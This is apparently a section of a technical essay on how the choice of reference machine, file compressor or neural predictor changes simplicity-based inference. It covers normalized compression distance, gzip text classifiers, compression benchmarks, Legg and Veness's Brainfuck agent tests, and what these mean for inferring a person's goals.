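Switching from one ordinary language to another can reverse a lead of 5 bits. Tromp's paper gives two versions of a function that lets a program call itself. In the lambda code, Haskell Curry's version takes 25 bits and Alan Turing's takes 30. Tromp's translations into combinators take 65 and 59 bits, so odds of 32 to 1 for Curry's version become 64 to 1 for Turing's. Shorter translations may exist. But a single character in Chaitin's LISP takes 7 bits, so a designer could reverse a 5-bit lead without noticing.

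A lead of 50 bits gives odds of about 10^15 to one. Small differences in punctuation are unlikely to reverse it unless they occur many times, but a difference in what the language supplies could. The constant for Chaitin's bit-reading routine is 329 bits larger in the book version of his LISP than in the third version. If t needed a routine that was this much shorter in one version than in another, and h didn't, switching to the version with the shorter routine would put t far ahead.

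A 500-bit lead gives h odds of about 10^150 to one. Tromp's two compiler constants sum to 747 bits, so the theorem allows h to fall 247 bits behind after a switch between even these small, closely related languages.

A reversal that large would need a substantial piece of program that only one of the goals uses and that is much shorter in one language than in the other. Chaitin's extra command saved 768 bits in one program, so this can happen. It is less likely if h and t share most of their content, such as a model of Alice and her garden, because a command that shortens one will then usually shorten the other too. In that case, a 500-bit lead would probably survive most changes between ordinary languages, but this is a judgment about the two goals and doesn't follow from the theorem. With the interpreters listed above, the theorem guarantees that a lead survives a change between the lambda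 code and C only if it exceeds 5,200 bits, and between the lambda code and the full LISP only if it exceeds about 164,000.

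## How the choice of compressor or training machine changes inference

No working system can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so engineers replace it with something they can run, such as a file compressor, a small programming language or a trained neural network. Each has its own biases, and switching between them can change the conclusion. The calculations below are original unless the text names a source.

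A compressed file is in effect a program, and the decompressor is the reference machine that runs it. The decompressor for gzip, a common file compressor, can write new text and copy earlier text, but it isn't universal. It can't calculate the digits of pi, so a gzip file of a million digits takes hundreds of kilobytes, even though a very short program can print them. So, as with Romano and colleagues' language, no compiler constant limits how much the compressed sizes from two compressors can differ.

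### Normalized compression distance

Two files are similar if one helps to compress the other. The normalized compression distance, or NCD, turns this into a number:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two files joined end to end. A value near 0 means that the joined file is hardly larger than one file alone. A value near 1 means that the files share nothing the compressor can use.

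Take a toy compressor that works from left to right. Writing a letter takes one byte, and copying any stretch of earlier text takes two. The file abcdef contains no repeats, so it takes 6 bytes. An exact copy placed after it adds only 2, so

NCD = (8 − 6) / 6 = 0.33.

The file defghi also takes 6 bytes alone. After abcdef, the compressor uses 2 bytes to copy def and 3 to write ghi. The joined file therefore takes 11 bytes, and the distance is 5/6, or 0.83. The exact copy is much closer, as it should be.

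Now suppose the compressor can copy only from the last five letters. Each letter of the exact copy last occurred six letters earlier, so the compressor has to write them all again. The joined file takes 12 bytes, and the distance from abcdef to its own copy is 1. When defghi follows abcdef, the shared letters def are still within reach, so that distance stays at 0.83, and abcdef is now closer to defghi than to itself. Reversing the order of those two files raises their distance to 1, because def then recurs nine letters later, out of reach.

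### Windows, blocks and file order

Some real compressors have similar limits. According to *Normalized Information Distance* (2008), the longest usable files are 32 kilobytes for gzip and 450 kilobytes for bzip2, which rearranges text in blocks. PPMZ, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it, has no limit on file size.

The theory behind NCD assumes a "normal" compressor. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) lists the conditions, including that joining a file to a copy of itself must not increase the compressed size, and that the order in which two files are joined must not change it. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) allows small violations that grow with the logarithm of the file length.

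In *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005), Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente tested gzip, bzip2 and PPMZ on 14 standard files, all under a megabyte. The compressors sometimes violated the condition about copies, and the size of the error depended strongly on the sizes of the files and the compressor's window, the stretch of text it can use at once.

*Information Distance* (2012) reports that the distance from a mitochondrial DNA sequence to itself, which should be near zero, was between 0.002 and 0.006 with PPMZ but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. The paper still calls the method "more-or-less robust" to the type of compressor, and it found gzip adequate for books but "no good" for genomics. File order seems to matter less in practice. *Clustering by compression* reports that changing the order makes only small differences for gzip and PPMZ, and block-based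 compressors are nearly symmetric by design.

Cutting a file into pieces also changes its compressed size. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 32 percent of its original size. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on neural networks as universal predictors, reports 48 percent for the same text cut into 2,048-byte pieces.

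### The gzip classifier and later comparisons

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues made compression a popular baseline for classifying text. Their method, which needs no training, uses gzip to measure the NCD between a new text and each labeled example, then chooses a label based on the nearest examples.

The measured accuracy of such a method depends partly on how the test scores ties. Suppose the method uses the two nearest examples, their labels disagree 30 percent of the time, and one of the labels is always right when they do. Counting a tie as correct if either label is right adds 30 percentage points to the accuracy, while choosing between the labels at random adds 15 on average.

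Hurwitz and colleagues' reference method uses gzip, NCD and a single nearest example, which avoids such ties. They vary the compressor, the similarity formula, the way of joining files and the rule for choosing a label. The table shows accuracy with 1,000 training examples. The reference method's figures are their best results minus the gains they report.

| Data | Reference method | Best compression method | Best conventional method |
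|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 63% | 80% | 82% |
| Android malware | 79% | 81% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 27% | 89% | 89% |

Most of the accuracy gain for digits comes from changing the encoding. If the bytes of one image are placed after those of another, a compressor can reuse little of the first image when compressing the second. Hurwitz and colleagues report that adding the images pixel by pixel instead, with no other change, raises accuracy from 27 to 85 percent.

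Changing a single compressor's settings can also affect accuracy. Zstandard, a newer compressor, has a level setting that controls how thoroughly it searches for patterns. Raising the level from 3 to 15 improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations, by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

Better compression doesn't guarantee better classification. Large language models compress text much more tightly than gzip, because a model that assigns high probability to the next symbol can encode it in few bits. But in tests that Hurwitz and colleagues describe, language models that compressed better did not classify more accurately. This is probably because two joined texts are unlike anything in the training data, so the model makes poor use of what they share. For images, one kind of neural compressor did beat traditional ones when there were few labeled examples.

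### Which data count as simple

Which kinds of data count as simple depends on the compressor. The table shows compressed sizes as a percentage of the original, from experiments by Delétang and colleagues that Genewein and colleagues review. FLAC is an audio format, and the two neural networks were trained only on text. Each compressed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
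|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Speech is simpler than text under gzip and FLAC, but more complex under both networks. In a typical piece, speech is about 1,570 bits shorter than text under gzip, while text is about 2,080 bits shorter than speech under Chinchilla. A prior of 2^(−L), where L is the compressed length in bits, would therefore overwhelmingly favor speech under gzip and text under Chinchilla. These pieces are long, so the gaps are much larger than those between two short goals. But both compressors are ordinary tools that nobody designed to produce this disagreement.

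The figures for the networks leave out the size of the networks. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, or 1.1 trillion bits, and a decompressor needs all of them. Like a compiler constant, this overhead stays the same however much text is compressed. Compared with gzip, Chinchilla saves about 40 percent of a text's original size, so it would need to compress about 350 gigabytes of text to save as much space as its parameters take up. The designer decides whether the parameters count as part of the goal or part of the machine.

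Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small networks could learn to compress several kinds of data well, even when the networks' own size was added to that of the compressed data. But they transferred weakly to kinds of data absent from their training. The training data therefore strongly influence which objects look simple.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls ordinary compressors and neural predictors weak tests of Solomonoff-like induction. It favors estimates based on the output of small machines, as in Soler-Toscano and colleagues' enumerations. Those estimates cover only short strings, so for larger objects researchers use block decomposition, which divides an object into small blocks and combines their estimates. The paper acknowledges that the result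 depends on how the object is divided.

*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* compares block decomposition with entropy, which depends only on how often symbols occur. Block decomposition often tracked a network's training error more closely than entropy did, particularly in small networks, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. The method seems to detect some structure that entropy misses, but that doesn't make its ranking of two goals correct, because it still relies on a particular class of small machines.

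### Testing agents on a small language

Legg and Veness turned the Legg-Hutter score into a practical test by using Brainfuck as the reference machine. They generated random programs, treated each one as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards. Random sampling automatically gives simple environments more weight.

In each round, the agent's action goes on the program's input tape. The program's first output symbol is the reward and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They also discarded programs that never read input or never wrote output, and those that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round.

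They compared six agents. One acted at random, and another, Freq, ignored its observations and usually chose the action with the highest average reward so far. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the expected order, from the random agent to Freq, the three Q-learning agents and MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes, the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it learned more slowly.

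Legg and Veness also varied the machine's number of tape symbols from 2 to 20, used more symbols for each observation, gave programs more time and swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. The results were qualitatively the same, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on minor details of the encoding.

The result is weaker evidence about other languages, because every variant was still Brainfuck. The researchers also tuned the agents' settings to score best on this machine, and those settings might do worse on another. They acknowledge that they tried only Brainfuck and call for tests on other reference machines. They suggest that a machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments based on lists, and that one like the logic language Prolog would favor environments with logical rules.

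*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which introduced the score, predicts that switching between simple reference machines will matter little for highly intelligent agents. It also reports that natural choices of machine did not much affect the ranking of some simple agents.

Agents with similar scores could easily swap ranks under a new language. Suppose one agent scores 10 points more than another in environments where observations matter, and 10 points less in the rest. If the first kind of environment has 60 percent of the weight, the first agent wins by 2 points on average. If a new language reduces that share to 40 percent, it loses by 2 points. This shift changes the odds between the two kinds of environment by a factor of only 2.25, or less than 1.2 bits.

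Legg and Veness also discuss a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that replaces random programs with small worlds of 3, 6 or 9 states and uses gzip to measure the worlds' complexity. People did no better on it than a simple Q-learning agent. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, the choice of environments kept the test from measuring most of what people are good at.

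### Networks trained on a universal machine's output

One can train a predictor on the output of random programs instead of using the programs to test an agent. A network that predicted this output perfectly would have learned the universal prior of the machine that ran the programs, except for the effects of limits on program length and running time.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the output of programs written in BrainPhoque, their variant of Brainfuck. BrainPhoque has seven instructions and a separate output tape, and it ignores unmatched brackets so that every program is valid. Each program could use 200 memory cells, run for 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes, including transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that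 updates a memory after each symbol. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million in total.

Larger networks generally made better predictions. All of them beat a benchmark based on the length of a simplified version of the program behind each sequence, although Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this benchmark as loose. Beating it was still an achievement, because the networks had only the programs' output to work from.

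Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested whether this training helped with other data. On 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, transformers benefited most, but their accuracy rose only slightly above random guessing. LSTMs benefited most on sequences in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that the output of a universal machine contains patterns that are useful elsewhere. The results show some transfer from BrainPhoque, but they do not show that another machine would have given the same amount.

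All the universal training data came from BrainPhoque programs, but how those programs are sampled also affects which machine the network learns to imitate. Programs made of uniformly random instructions rarely do anything interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled from a different distribution that made interesting programs 137 times as common, a shift of about 7 bits. As with Sterkenburg's biased coin, changing the distribution amounts to choosing another machine, and a 7-bit shift would be enough to reverse the 5-bit lead that Alice's plant-health goal has.

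Networks also learn the particular biases of their training data. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment with sequences from a coin whose chance of heads changes at hidden times, where one of two rules determined when changes were likely. Networks trained on one rule came within roughly a hundredth of a bit of the ideal predictor over 256 tosses. They did less well on sequences from the other rule, as did the ideal predictor for the first rule. This experiment directly tests a changed prior, although neither rule comes from a universal machine.

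A network can also stop matching an ideal predictor outside its training conditions. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks on sequences four times as long as those in training, transformers failed while LSTMs did much better. Two networks trained on data from the same machine can therefore make different predictions because their architectures differ.

The review by Genewein and colleagues, like *From AGI to ASI*, recommends training on large and varied data instead of choosing a universal machine. In the review, this data is code, mathematics and other human writing. The choice of documents then has the same role as the choice of machine. The review describes no comparison between networks trained on two different universal machines.

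### From predictions to goals

None of these experiments tests whether two compressors, or networks trained on two machines, would select the same goal from a person's behavior. Classification by compression comes closest, because it can assign a new file to the category that gives it the shortest code.

For news articles, the reference method was right 63 percent of the time and the best compression method 80 percent, so the two must have given different answers for at least 17 percent of the articles. For digits, the figure is at least 62 percent. Hurwitz and colleagues could tell which method was better because every article and digit had a known label. No such label is available if one compressor implies that Alice values healthy plants and another implies that she values tending them.

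Researchers could test whether the choice of compressor changes the inferred goal by simulating people whose goals they had programmed. They could record the simulated behavior, rank the candidate goals with several compressors, and count how often the same goal came first. High agreement would be somewhat reassuring, but the compressors could all share a bias, as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs suggest.

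Good predictions don't determine what an agent will do, either. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out that a network can predict its training records perfectly and still be wrong about actions that nobody took in those records, much as AIXI on a dogmatic machine is wrong about the garden tap.

File compressors are also too coarse for some of these comparisons because they produce whole bytes. A goal of 40 bits takes at least 5 bytes, and one of 45 bits takes at least 6. The difference grows from 5 bits to 8, which raises the odds from 32:1 to 256:1. If the goals took 41 and 46 bits instead, both would take 6 bytes, and the odds would be even.
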